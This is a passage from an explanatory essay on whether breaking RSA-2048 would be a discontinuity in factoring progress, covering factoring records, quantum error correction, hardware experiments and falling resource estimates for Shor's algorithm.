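| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, credits Eric Lu with factoring RSA-260 and confirms that the previous record dated from February 2020. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, publishes the two prime factors of RSA-896, which anyone can check by multiplying them. RSA-270, which is one bit shorter, was also factored in 2026.

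The factoring record was broken twice in 16 days, but only the second result was ahead of the trend. From 1999 to February 2020, the record rose by about 15 bits a year. RSA-260 added 33 bits, a little over two years' worth at that rate, but took six and a half years. RSA-896 added another 34 bits 16 days later. At the average rate up to that point, 13 bits a year, this is a discontinuity of about two and a half years, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires. Weis had used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the processors were idle. This was a small hardware overhang, and adapting the software was enough to end it.

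Now suppose that the next number to fall is RSA-2048 itself, early in 2027, by whatever method. In bits, the sum is:

1999 to 2026: 896 − 512 = 384 bits in 27.1 years, or 14.2 bits a year
Still to go: 2,048 − 896 = 1,152 bits
1,152 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 81 years

Taking off the few months since September 2026 leaves a discontinuity of about 80 years. But bits are a questionable unit, since a key twice as long is far more than twice as hard to break. The logarithm of the work that the number field sieve would need is arguably a better guide to difficulty. By the formula in the previous section, a 512-bit number takes about 2^63.9 steps, an 896-bit number 2^81.9 and RSA-2048 2^116.9:

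1999 to 2026: 81.9 − 63.9 = 18 doublings in 27.1 years, or 0.66 a year
Still to go: 116.9 − 81.9 = 35 doublings
35 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 53 years

The second answer is smaller because each extra bit adds less work as numbers get longer. Both answers fall in AI Impacts' moderate range, below every event in the table of ten. They depend on where the trend starts. Counting only from February 2020, the record rose by about 10 bits a year, so 1,152 bits would be about 113 years of progress, enough to count as a large jump. The discontinuity gets smaller if the jump comes later. If nobody set another record until RSA-2048 was factored in 2040, about 14 of the 81 years would have passed, and the discontinuity would be 67 years.

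### A "singular discontinuity"

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, open *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* with a much stronger claim. They expect the arrival of code-breaking quantum computers to be "a singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". They don't name a measure, but they can't mean the length of the largest number factored, because the jump on that measure would be smaller than the one a bridge produced in 1931.

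The statement makes more sense if it refers to the share of public keys in use that an attacker could break by mathematics alone. For properly made keys of the recommended length, that share has been about zero for decades. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer that had done half the calculation in advance could find the private key behind a Bitcoin payment in about nine minutes. It could also attack any other key on the same curve, so the share might rise from about zero to a large fraction as soon as such a machine worked.

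AI Impacts sets such cases aside. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number of these scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counted as infinitely many years of progress but was unimportant. The group argues that if something starting from zero matters, it should cause a jump in some broader measure that already has a history. For broken keys, one candidate is the yearly loss from fraud and theft. Whether that would jump depends on how many people still relied on the old keys when a quantum computer able to break them arrived, and people can change that number beforehand. Babbush and colleagues urge them to do so, and point out that post-quantum cryptography already protects some internet traffic.

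The claim is most convincing for property that nobody can move to new keys. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that exposes the public key, and up to 2.3 million dormant and vulnerable coins in all. If the owners have lost their private keys, no upgrade will protect the coins, which will stay where they are until somebody can take them.

### Whether an unusable advance counts

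One could argue that nothing jumped in 1994, because Shor's algorithm only reduced the number of steps needed on a machine that does not exist. AI Impacts also left out measures that are very far from anyone's concern, and this could be one of them.

A jump in progress doesn't have to be useful, though, at least by AI Impacts' definition. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, but it still counts as 400 years of progress in ship size. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month, and was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Unlike Shor's algorithm in 1994, both existed as working machines. That difference is a good reason to say that the factoring record did not jump, but it doesn't rule out a jump in some other measure.

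In 1994, Shor's algorithm suddenly expanded what a future quantum computer of a given size could do, although nobody had yet built a large one. Until then, the main known use for a large quantum computer was to simulate other quantum systems. Afterwards the same machine, with no change to its design, would also be able to read private messages and forge signatures.

In October 2026, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved a new upper limit on the time an ordinary computer needs to factor an n-bit number N without relying on chance. The best proven limit had been N^(1/5+o(1)), or about 2⁴¹⁰ steps for RSA-2048 if the o(1) term is ignored. Rousseau showed that for any whole number k, the time grows no faster than 2^(n/k), up to a constant that depends on k. The proven limit plainly jumped, and the note appeared within a day of the results it builds on. But mathematicians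 already believed that the number field sieve does at least this well, so the theorem, unlike Shor's algorithm, gives nobody a reason to pay more for a computer.

An advance like Shor's can have no effect on a record for years and then raise it all at once. Grace thinks this happened with aeroplanes. They had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

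AI Impacts argues, by contrast, that a sudden gain in usefulness can attract enough spending to keep the jump in value for money modest. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would then be a great leap in speed but a modest one in value for money. The group offers this as theory and finds some support in nuclear weapons, which were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. If the argument holds for quantum computers, Shor's algorithm should have drawn money into building a large machine by making one more valuable, and part of the 1994 jump would have led to faster progress in hardware.

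## Why the hardware lagged: noise and error correction

More money for hardware could not have produced a code-breaking machine in 1994, because nobody knew how to design one that could overcome noise. Jaques puts the error rate of today's gates close to 0.1%, and sometimes at 0.01%. At 0.1%, a calculation of 1,000 gates runs without error about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 attempts. Factoring RSA-2048 takes more than a billion gates in a row. At the 0.1% rate, the probability that they all work has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. To factor RSA-2048 through better engineering alone, physicists would need gates that fail less than once in a billion operations.

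### The objections of the 1990s

Several prominent physicists thought that noise would prevent anyone from ever using Shor's algorithm. Rolf Landauer of IBM compared quantum computers to the analogue computers that digital ones had replaced. A digital chip pushes every voltage back towards 0 or 1 at each step, so small deviations disappear. A qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so if a gate rotates the qubit slightly too far, nothing pushes it back, and later gates add more errors.

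William Unruh calculated in 1995 how contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. He found that any calculation lasting longer than a very short time, set by the temperature, would require that contact to be extremely weak. Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who ran experiments on single atoms and photons in Paris, asked in a 1996 article whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare. They expected experiments to teach physicists why large machines fail rather than how to build them.

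The usual remedy for noise also seemed unavailable. Ordinary error correction relies on copies. In an example from the cr.yp.to blog, a sender transmits each bit three times so that the receiver can take a majority vote. But quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring the qubits to take a vote would destroy the superposition.

### Codes that check without looking

Shor found a way round this in 1995. In a simplified version, the encoder spreads a qubit with amplitudes a and b over three qubits in the joint state a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, without copying it. The machine then checks whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If only the middle qubit has flipped, neither pair agrees. If only the first has flipped, the first pair disagrees and the last pair agrees. The results locate the error, but they are the same for 000 as for 111, so they reveal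 nothing about a and b, and the superposition survives.

These checks also answer Landauer's objection. Suppose a faulty gate turns one qubit slightly, so that the flipped state has an amplitude of 0.01. With probability 0.9999, the check finds agreement and removes the small rotation. With probability 0.0001, it finds disagreement and leaves the qubit completely flipped, which the machine can reverse. Measurement therefore reduces a continuous range of errors to two cases, flipped or not flipped, much as a digital chip treats a range of voltages as 0 or 1.

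Qubits can also suffer an error that ordinary bits can't, in which the sign between two parts of a superposition changes. Shor's full code used nine qubits, in three blocks of three, to correct either kind of error on any one of them. Andrew Steane published a seven-qubit code in 1996, and according to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), later codes needed only five.

### The threshold theorem

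A code alone is not enough, because its checks and repairs use the same faulty gates as the rest of the computation. Extra qubits add more places for errors, and a badly designed repair can spread one error to several qubits. In 1996 Shor showed how to arrange checks and gates so that a single fault stays contained. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and the team of Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek then proved versions of the threshold theorem. If each component's failure probability is below a fixed threshold, adding redundancy removes errors faster than it introduces them, so a calculation of any length can be made as reliable as desired.

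One way to prove the threshold theorem is to nest codes inside each other. Suppose a code fails only when two of its parts fail together, and 100 pairs of parts could cause this. A physical error rate of p then becomes an encoded error rate of about 100p². If p is 0.1%, the first level of encoding gives an error rate of 10⁻⁴. Encoding the encoded qubits again gives 10⁻⁶, a third level gives 10⁻¹⁰ and a fourth gives 10⁻¹⁸. The threshold in this example is 1%. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by a constant but squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. If p starts above the threshold, at 2% for example, the first level raises the error rate to 4% and every further level raises it more.

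The threshold theorem lowered the requirement from almost perfect gates to fairly good ones, assuming that errors in different places are mostly unrelated. It did not show that anyone could build a machine that met this requirement. The early codes needed error rates far lower than laboratories could achieve at the time.

For the first few years, then, running Shor's algorithm required new ideas as well as better hardware. A government that had decided in 1994 to spend billions on a code-breaking quantum computer would have had no workable design to build. Bernstein, who had hoped to find a flaw in the idea of quantum computing, writes on the cr.yp.to blog that by the end of 2002 he had concluded that the literature described in detail how to build a machine for the algorithm. That was eight years after Shor's discovery, and the hardware still fell short of what the design required.

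### The surface code

Most plans for that hardware use the surface code, which grew out of work by Kitaev in 1997. Its physical qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours, which suits chips. Half are data qubits, which hold the encoded information. The rest are measure qubits, which repeatedly check whether the two to four data qubits around them agree. Some checks detect flips and others detect changes of sign.

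A single flipped data qubit sets off the checks on either side of it. If several neighbouring qubits flip in a line, only the checks at the two ends of the line go off. A program called the decoder, running on an ordinary computer, uses these signals to work out the most likely set of errors.

The danger is a line of errors that crosses the whole patch, because it changes the logical qubit without setting off any check. The number of data qubits in the shortest such line is the code's distance, d. Take a row of seven. If three qubits in it flip, the decoder correctly blames those three. If four flip, the same signals would follow from flips in the other three, which is likelier. The decoder therefore "repairs" the wrong three and completes the line. A patch of distance 7 fails when four errors line up, and in general it takes (d + 1)/2. This gives the scaling law:

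logical error rate ≈ A × (p/p_threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate and A is a constant that depends on the device. A patch needs d² data qubits and d² − 1 measure qubits, or 2d² − 1 in all.

Preskill shows in *Quantum computing 40 years later* why a threshold exists. A line of length L can start in about d places and has at most three directions to go at each step, so there are at most d × 3^L such lines. A line can cause a failure only if at least half of its qubits have actually flipped, which has a probability of at most 2^L × p^(L/2). Multiplying these two bounds gives d × (36p)^(L/2). If p is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, lengthening a line reduces its probability faster than it increases the number of possible lines, so a larger patch is safer. This rough argument assumes the checks are perfect. For real circuits, in which the checks fail too, *Teleportation of Logical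 Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) puts the threshold at about 1%.

### How many qubits one reliable qubit costs

The plain version of Shor's algorithm uses about 340 billion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048, so a logical error rate of around 10⁻¹² is a sensible target. Setting A to 1 and the threshold to 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the physical error rate is 0.9%, just below the threshold. Increasing the distance from d to d + 2 then multiplies the logical error rate by 0.9. Getting below 10⁻¹² takes 263 factors of 0.9, so (d + 1)/2 = 263 and d = 525. One logical qubit then needs 2 × 525² − 1 = 551,249 physical qubits.

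At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, each factor is one tenth, so twelve are enough. The code distance is then 23, and each logical qubit requires 1,057 physical qubits.

| Physical error rate | Error reduction per step | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.11 times | 525 | 551,249 |
| 0.5% | 2 times | 79 | 12,481 |
| 0.1% | 10 times | 23 | 1,057 |

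A ninefold improvement in the gates cuts the size of the machine about 500-fold, so merely crossing the threshold is of little practical use. The last row is close to Jaques's rule of thumb of roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit for Shor's algorithm. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* gives a figure nearer 3,000 at the same physical error rate. High-rate codes might need far fewer. *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* (Bravyi and Cross, 2023) describes one that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits, compared with nearly 3,000 for the surface code.

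### Memories that improve with size

For years, experimenters' larger codes performed worse than their smaller ones, because the extra qubits added more errors than they removed. Google reported the first clear reversal on a surface code in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The team ran patches of distance 3, 5 and 7 on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. Each increase in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest patch, which used 101 qubits, had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks. It held its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

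A factor of 2.14 puts Willow near the middle row of the table. Google calculated that a logical error rate of one in a million would take a patch of distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits. Extending the trend to 10⁻¹² gives distance 63 and 7,937 qubits. But if better gates halved the physical error rate, the distance-27 patch would be about 16,000 times more reliable.

The decoder also has to keep up with the chip. Willow-type chips complete a cycle every 1.1 microseconds, and a decoder that falls behind builds up a backlog that can slow the calculation exponentially. On a separate 72-qubit chip, Google's decoder kept pace for a million cycles at distance 5, with some loss of accuracy.

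In November 2025, *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) reported an error rate of 0.077% per cycle on a Willow processor, about half the 2024 figure. The method reuses the signals from the error checks to train a program that keeps adjusting the chip's controls as they drift.

Trapped-ion machines, which hold charged atoms in electric fields and can move them around, have since reduced errors much further. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Quantinuum's Helios machine to run colour codes, a family whose smallest useful member is Steane's seven-qubit code. Each step in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold. At distance 7, with 73 qubits, it was about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle, which Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported as a record. The estimate is based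 on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. If the trend continued down to an error rate of 10⁻¹², a logical qubit would need distance 21 and 661 physical qubits.

Part of the improvement came from dealing with an error that the simplest theory leaves out. Each ion has two energy levels that serve as 0 and 1, but it can slip into any of six others, and it then disrupts every gate it takes part in. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses during the calculation to push such ions back into the original two levels. At distance 5, this made the logical qubit eight times more reliable than the circuit-level remedy did alone.

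### Gates on encoded qubits

A quantum computer must operate on its qubits as well as store them. Aaronson (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, notes in *The Google Willow thing* that Google's 2024 experiment had a single logical qubit and attempted no operations on it. Google told him it would claim a truly fault-tolerant qubit only when its encoded two-qubit gates failed about once in a million operations.

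On a chip with fixed qubits, engineers perform such gates by lattice surgery. They merge two patches by switching on extra checks along the border, which reveals whether the two logical qubits agree, and then separate the patches again. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (June 2026) reported this for two distance-3 patches. A month later, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported a fuller set of gates on a 107-qubit chip. The two-qubit gate had an average fidelity of 0.643, where 1 is perfect and a random output scores 0.25. Errors in preparing and measuring the states account for some of the loss. Even so, gates like these are too unreliable for a useful calculation, and a distance-3 code gives little protection against errors.

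Helios does far better. A typical two-qubit operation on its bare ions fails about 9.5 times in 10,000, and Lavasani and colleagues cut that to 0.7 times in 10,000 by encoding each qubit at distance 5. Helios can bring any two ions together, so it can apply a gate to two logical qubits without surgery, by pairing each physical qubit in one with a physical qubit in the other.

All these operations belong to a limited set, the Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, but Shor's algorithm also needs Toffoli gates, which are outside the set. Engineers usually supply non-Clifford gates by preparing extra qubits in a particular "magic state" and using one up for each gate. These states have to be very pure. In October 2026, *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced that Google's hardware could produce them by cultivation,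 a method that grows a magic state in stages and throws away attempts that fail a check. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that cultivation on 54 of Willow's qubits left an error rate of about one in 10,000, forty times lower than without the method. Quantinuum has not yet shown the equivalent for its larger colour codes.

The two leading kinds of machine therefore have different weaknesses. Ion machines make fewer errors, but Aaronson estimates that superconducting gates are about a thousand times faster. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, calls speed the main constraint on ion machines now. At a thousandth of the speed, a calculation that takes a superconducting machine a week would take almost twenty years.

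Neutral atoms, which physicists hold in place with laser light, offer large numbers of qubits. Jaques mentions arrays of thousands, but notes that the experimenters had not shown two-qubit gates on them. In September 2026 the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Its distance-2 code can detect an error but not correct it (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*).

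Error detection makes results look good, because experimenters can discard every run in which a check finds an error. Gidney objected to this in a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*. The comment was about a 2024 experiment by Microsoft and Quantinuum that entangled 12 logical qubits and discarded between 10% and 50% of runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so a calculation as long as Shor's algorithm needs codes that correct errors as well as detect them. If each round of checks ruled out 10% of the remaining runs, about 35% would survive ten rounds, but only one in 10⁴⁵ or so would survive a thousand.

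### Whether a large machine is possible at all

A few sceptics still doubt that error correction will ever work on the necessary scale. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argues that the theorems supporting it are about idealised devices, and that no one can prepare a state, apply a gate or measure a qubit exactly as they describe. He also points out that a machine with 1,000 qubits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuous amplitudes, more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which he thinks would make a sensible engineer lose interest.

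The argument from the number of amplitudes is weak. Bernstein replies on the cr.yp.to blog that a laptop generating 1,000 random bits also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, each with its own probability, but handles only 1,000 bits. He also says that 1.414 is precise enough for the square root of 2, and that published tables show how physical errors affect logical errors. Dyakonov wrote in 2018 that researchers never discussed the required precision, but removed the claim after readers pointed to papers that did.

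Dyakonov's doubts about the assumptions behind error correction deserve more respect. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, Aaronson quotes him citing Aharonov, who helped to prove the threshold theorem and still wondered, "Are the assumptions on the noise correct?" Preskill, commenting on the same post, agreed that theorists should do more to connect those assumptions to real devices, though he could find no concrete objection to error correction in Dyakonov's paper. Aaronson finds it striking that Dyakonov names no principle that would make large quantum computers impossible, but he objects most to the paper's conclusion. Dyakonov had argued only that the question was open and that the machines would have specialised uses, yet he predicted that the field would soon die out, as scientific bubbles do after about twenty years. The field is now bigger than ever, more than a decade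 after that prediction.

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts the threshold theorem but expects real noise to violate its assumptions. He thinks machines that create the complicated entangled states needed for error correction will suffer errors that strike many qubits together. If four qubits each fail independently once in a thousand cycles, all four fail together once in a trillion. A single event that hits all four once in a billion cycles would make simultaneous failure a thousand times more common, and better gates would not help.

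Google saw something like this when its team looked for rare failures using a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error at a time but can reach much lower error rates. On earlier chips, high-energy particles had caused bursts of errors about every ten seconds, which kept the rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶. Redesigned circuits removed that limit, but the team then found a new one at 10⁻¹⁰, from bursts that struck about once an hour and affected some 30 neighbouring qubits. In 2024 the team did not know what caused these bursts. The first limit was an engineering problem, which counts against Kalai's view that a general law is at work, but each improvement could expose another limit.

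Other evidence also favours the optimists. Aaronson points out that when several groups ran random circuits, output quality fell roughly as it would if gate errors were independent. Kalai disputes the statistics of Google's 2019 experiment and suspects its calibration, but Aaronson replies that the case no longer depends on one experiment or one company. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues found that error signals were correlated only within a round of checks or between adjacent rounds, with no sign of lasting disturbances.

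Gidney, who expects error correction to succeed, warns against reading too much into such results. In a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he notes that Willow's surface code failed about once in a thousand cycles, so often that even the old one-in-a-million bursts would have been hard to notice. The Helios results leave less room for undetected faults, but the distance-7 runs total only 580,000 cycles, so a fault that struck once in ten million cycles would have had about a 6% chance of appearing. A researcher whom Rini and Schirber (2024) interviewed about Willow likewise thought that new kinds of noise might matter as error rates fall.

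Gidney plans to declare victory over Kalai when a logical Clifford gate fails only about once in a trillion operations, because ordinary errors would then be too rare to hide anything else. He thinks there is an over 90% chance that at least one group will reach that rate before 2030. The encoded gates on Helios still fail about 70 million times as often as that.

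## How the estimated size of the machine has fallen

While physicists were improving qubits, other researchers were shrinking the calculation the qubits must perform. They report their progress as resource estimates of how many qubits and how much time a quantum computation would need under stated assumptions about the hardware. Nobody can test these estimates by running the algorithm yet, but specialists can check the arithmetic and debate the assumptions.

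A designer can often reduce the number of qubits by making the calculation longer, so using fewer qubits may not reduce the total resources needed. Spacetime volume, the number of physical qubits multiplied by the running time, measures both together. A machine with 1,000 qubits that runs for two days uses 2,000 qubit-days, the same as a machine with 2,000 qubits that runs for one day.

### The estimates since 2012

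According to *Predicting 2035*, the accepted estimate before 2019 was that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits. Google dates that estimate to 2012. In 2019, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* reduced it to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) then reduced it to less than a million.

Most of the 2026 estimates are for other kinds of machine. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses high-rate codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine made of movable atoms. In October, Londe's team published its estimate for cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that rarely suffer one of the two kinds of error. The table also includes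 Babbush and colleagues' estimate for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key.

| Date | Target | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid, surface code | 1 billion | about 16 hours (inferred) | about 670 (inferred) |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid, surface code | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid, surface code | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 4.5 |
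| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Longer connections, high-rate codes | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Movable atoms, high-rate codes | about 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Movable atoms, fewest qubits | about 11,000 | 117 years | about 470 |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Flat grid, surface code | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | under 0.01 |
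| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

The 2012 entries are inferred from the 2019 paper, which states that its spacetime volume was a hundredth of earlier estimates. A hundred times its 6.7 million qubit-days is 670 million, which a billion qubits would use in about 16 hours. Londe's team starts from the first surface-code estimates, around 10 billion qubit-days, and puts the total fall at five orders of magnitude.

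Some larger machines in the table would use far fewer qubit-days than the smallest. Jaques gives a running time of 117 years for the smallest atomic design, which would use almost as many qubit-days as the 2012 machine. Cain and colleagues present it mainly as proof that so few qubits could suffice, and suggest that future work focus on speed.

### Fewer qubits on the same hardware

The estimates of 2012, 2019 and 2025 are directly comparable because they assume much the same machine. It is a flat grid of qubits that runs the surface code. One gate in a thousand fails, a cycle of error checks takes a microsecond, and the control system reacts within ten microseconds. Nobody has built such a grid with a million qubits, but Google's much smaller Willow chip has the same layout and runs at nearly the same speed.

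Between 2012 and 2019 the estimated number of qubits fell fiftyfold, and the running time fell too. The fall in qubits between 2019 and 2025 came mostly from accepting a longer running time. Gidney's 2025 machine has 22 times fewer qubits than the one in the 2019 paper but runs 15 times longer, so the spacetime volume (qubits multiplied by running time) fell by only a third. Gidney then rounds the result up to a million qubits and a week to allow for unforeseen inefficiencies, which gives a volume of 7 million qubit-days, slightly more than in 2019.

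Engineers would still welcome this trade, since adding qubits is much harder than waiting a few more days. The machine also doesn't have to keep one calculation going for all five days, because the work is split into about nine separate runs of 12 hours each. No trade close to this one was available in 2019. The first method that used so few logical qubits, published in 2024, needed around a thousand times as many Toffoli gates as the 2019 method.

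The estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography has fallen similarly on the same hardware. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They allow 15 microseconds per gate, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The fastest earlier method required about 9 million physical qubits, on a machine that uses light, so the number of physical qubits needed has dropped almost twentyfold.

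Google did not publish its circuits, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) released the details of their design in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*. It needs 1,333 logical qubits, down from 2,124 in an earlier low-qubit design and close to Google's figure. However, the leading term of their formula gives about 16 billion Toffoli gates, roughly 180 times as many as Google's version, so their design would be much slower.

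Aaronson notes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that elliptic curves' short keys, ironically, make them an easier target than RSA-2048, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key length.

### The ideas that saved the qubits

One of the main savings for RSA comes from a shortcut that Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad published in 2017. It works because an RSA number is the product of two primes of similar size. The attacker picks a random g and computes h = g^(N−1) mod N on an ordinary computer. Since N = p × q,

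N − 1 = (p − 1)(q − 1) + (p + q − 2)

Raising g to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves remainder 1, so h is also the remainder of g^(p+q−2). The attacker uses the quantum computer to find the exponent d = p + q − 2, which is a discrete logarithm. Adding 2 to d gives the sum of the two primes, and the attacker already knows their product, so they can find the primes by solving a quadratic equation.

In the earlier example, where N = 77 and g = 18, h = 18⁷⁶ mod 77 = 4. The smallest positive exponent x for which 18ˣ mod 77 = 4 is 16. The two primes therefore add up to 16 + 2 = 18 and multiply to 77, so they are 7 and 11.

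d has only about half as many bits as N. Shor's original exponent register has 4,096 qubits for RSA-2048, but the shortcut needs little more than 1,024 if the attacker combines the results of several runs, each of which reveals part of the answer. Gidney uses 1,280 qubits and expects to need about nine runs. The shorter exponent also requires fewer multiplications in each run.

The next obstacle was the register that holds the remainders. According to Gidney, specialists widely assumed that arithmetic modulo an n-bit number needed at least n qubits, and every known method used at least 1.5n in all. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to avoid storing any number that long.

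Their method uses residue arithmetic, which replaces one large number with its remainders modulo several small primes. With the primes 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 1,001, the number 25 leaves remainders 4, 3 and 12, and 31 leaves 3, 9 and 5. Multiplying the two remainders for each prime, and reducing the result modulo that prime, gives 5, 5 and 8. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 775, which is 25 × 31. The small multiplications are independent, so a machine can do them one after another in the same small workspace.

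For RSA-2048, the quantum circuit uses about 21,000 primes of 21 bits each. It computes the remainder for one prime, adds that prime's share of the answer to a running total, then erases the remainder and reuses its qubits for the next prime. Gidney keeps only the top 33 bits of the running total, because rounding errors stay small in a sum, whereas in a long multiplication they would grow with every later step.

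The rounded function no longer repeats exactly, which is a problem because the Fourier transform relies on repetition. To address this, Gidney starts the running total in a superposition of many nearby values. This hides the digits that the rounding errors affect, so the measurement reveals nothing about the errors. Gidney estimates that the rounding and the hiding together spoil about 1.25% of runs.

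The 2024 method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048, and Gidney cut this to 6.5 billion. Part of the saving comes from processing six exponent qubits at a time and reading their combined effect from a lookup table of 64 values prepared by an ordinary computer. Between primes, Gidney also adds the difference between the old value and the new one rather than clearing the workspace completely. Compared with the 2019 algorithm, the new one needs 1,409 logical qubits instead of about 6,200, but a little over twice as many Toffoli gates.

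Residue arithmetic has a drawback that makes denser storage valuable. Older versions of the algorithm could reuse their exponent qubits, but the new method needs the whole exponent again for every prime, so 1,280 logical qubits must wait in storage for most of the run. An active logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits in this design. For the idle ones, Gidney adds a further layer of error checks that spans many surface-code patches, known as a yoke. The yoke catches some of the errors that a single patch would miss, so the patches can be smaller, and each idle logical qubit takes only 430 physical qubits. The total is then:

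1,280 idle logical qubits × 430 = 550,400
131 active logical qubits × 1,352 = 177,112
126 patches of working space × 1,352 = 170,352
Total = 897,864

If the idle qubits used ordinary patches, the machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits. If the exponent still had 4,096 qubits, storing it would take almost 1.8 million, even with the yokes. So none of the three ideas would have brought the estimate below a million on its own.

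The working space also shrank because the factories that make magic states for Toffoli gates went from 15 by 8 patches each in the 2019 design to 3 by 4 in Gidney's. Cultivation, the method that Google later demonstrated on Willow, replaces the first stage of purification and produces states with an error rate of about one in ten million. A second stage combines eight of these into one state for a Toffoli gate, with an error rate of about 28 × (10⁻⁷)², or 3 × 10⁻¹³. Over 6.5 billion gates, the chance that a faulty magic state spoils the calculation is about 0.2%.

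### Savings that need new hardware

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues changed those assumptions and reported almost exactly that reduction. They run a version of Gidney's algorithm on a different code, in which one block stores 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical ones. With the extra parts needed to perform gates, a block has 1,620 physical qubits, or about 100 for each logical qubit.

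The difficulty is the wiring. Each qubit in a surface code connects to four neighbours, whereas Babbush and colleagues say each qubit in Pinnacle needs ten connections, some of which must cross over others. The closest experiment that Jaques found used a chip called Kunlun, which ran a small code of the same family on 32 qubits. Its logical qubits were worse than its physical ones. Kunlun's longest connections measured 6.5 millimetres, and Jaques estimates that Pinnacle's larger blocks would need connections of 35 millimetres. A small chip for these codes therefore does not show that the long connections will work, whereas a small surface-code chip looks much like a corner of a large one.

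Webster and colleagues also have not yet designed a fast enough method for interpreting the error checks. The one they used finds the most likely explanation but is too slow to keep up with a running machine. They simulated gates on codes up to distance 10 and extrapolated to distance 24. Their result also depends heavily on the speed of the checks. With a check cycle of a millisecond instead of a microsecond, finishing in a month would take 9.5 million qubits at the same error rate.

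Aaronson considers the work serious and the result plausible, but worries that the codes are harder to build than the surface code, especially on superconducting chips. Babbush and colleagues think a flat chip with half a million qubits is probably easier to make than a smaller chip with so many long connections. Most of them work for Google, which builds flat chips, but their argument doesn't depend on that. More complicated wiring could raise the error rate, and the codes save qubits only if the error rate stays low.

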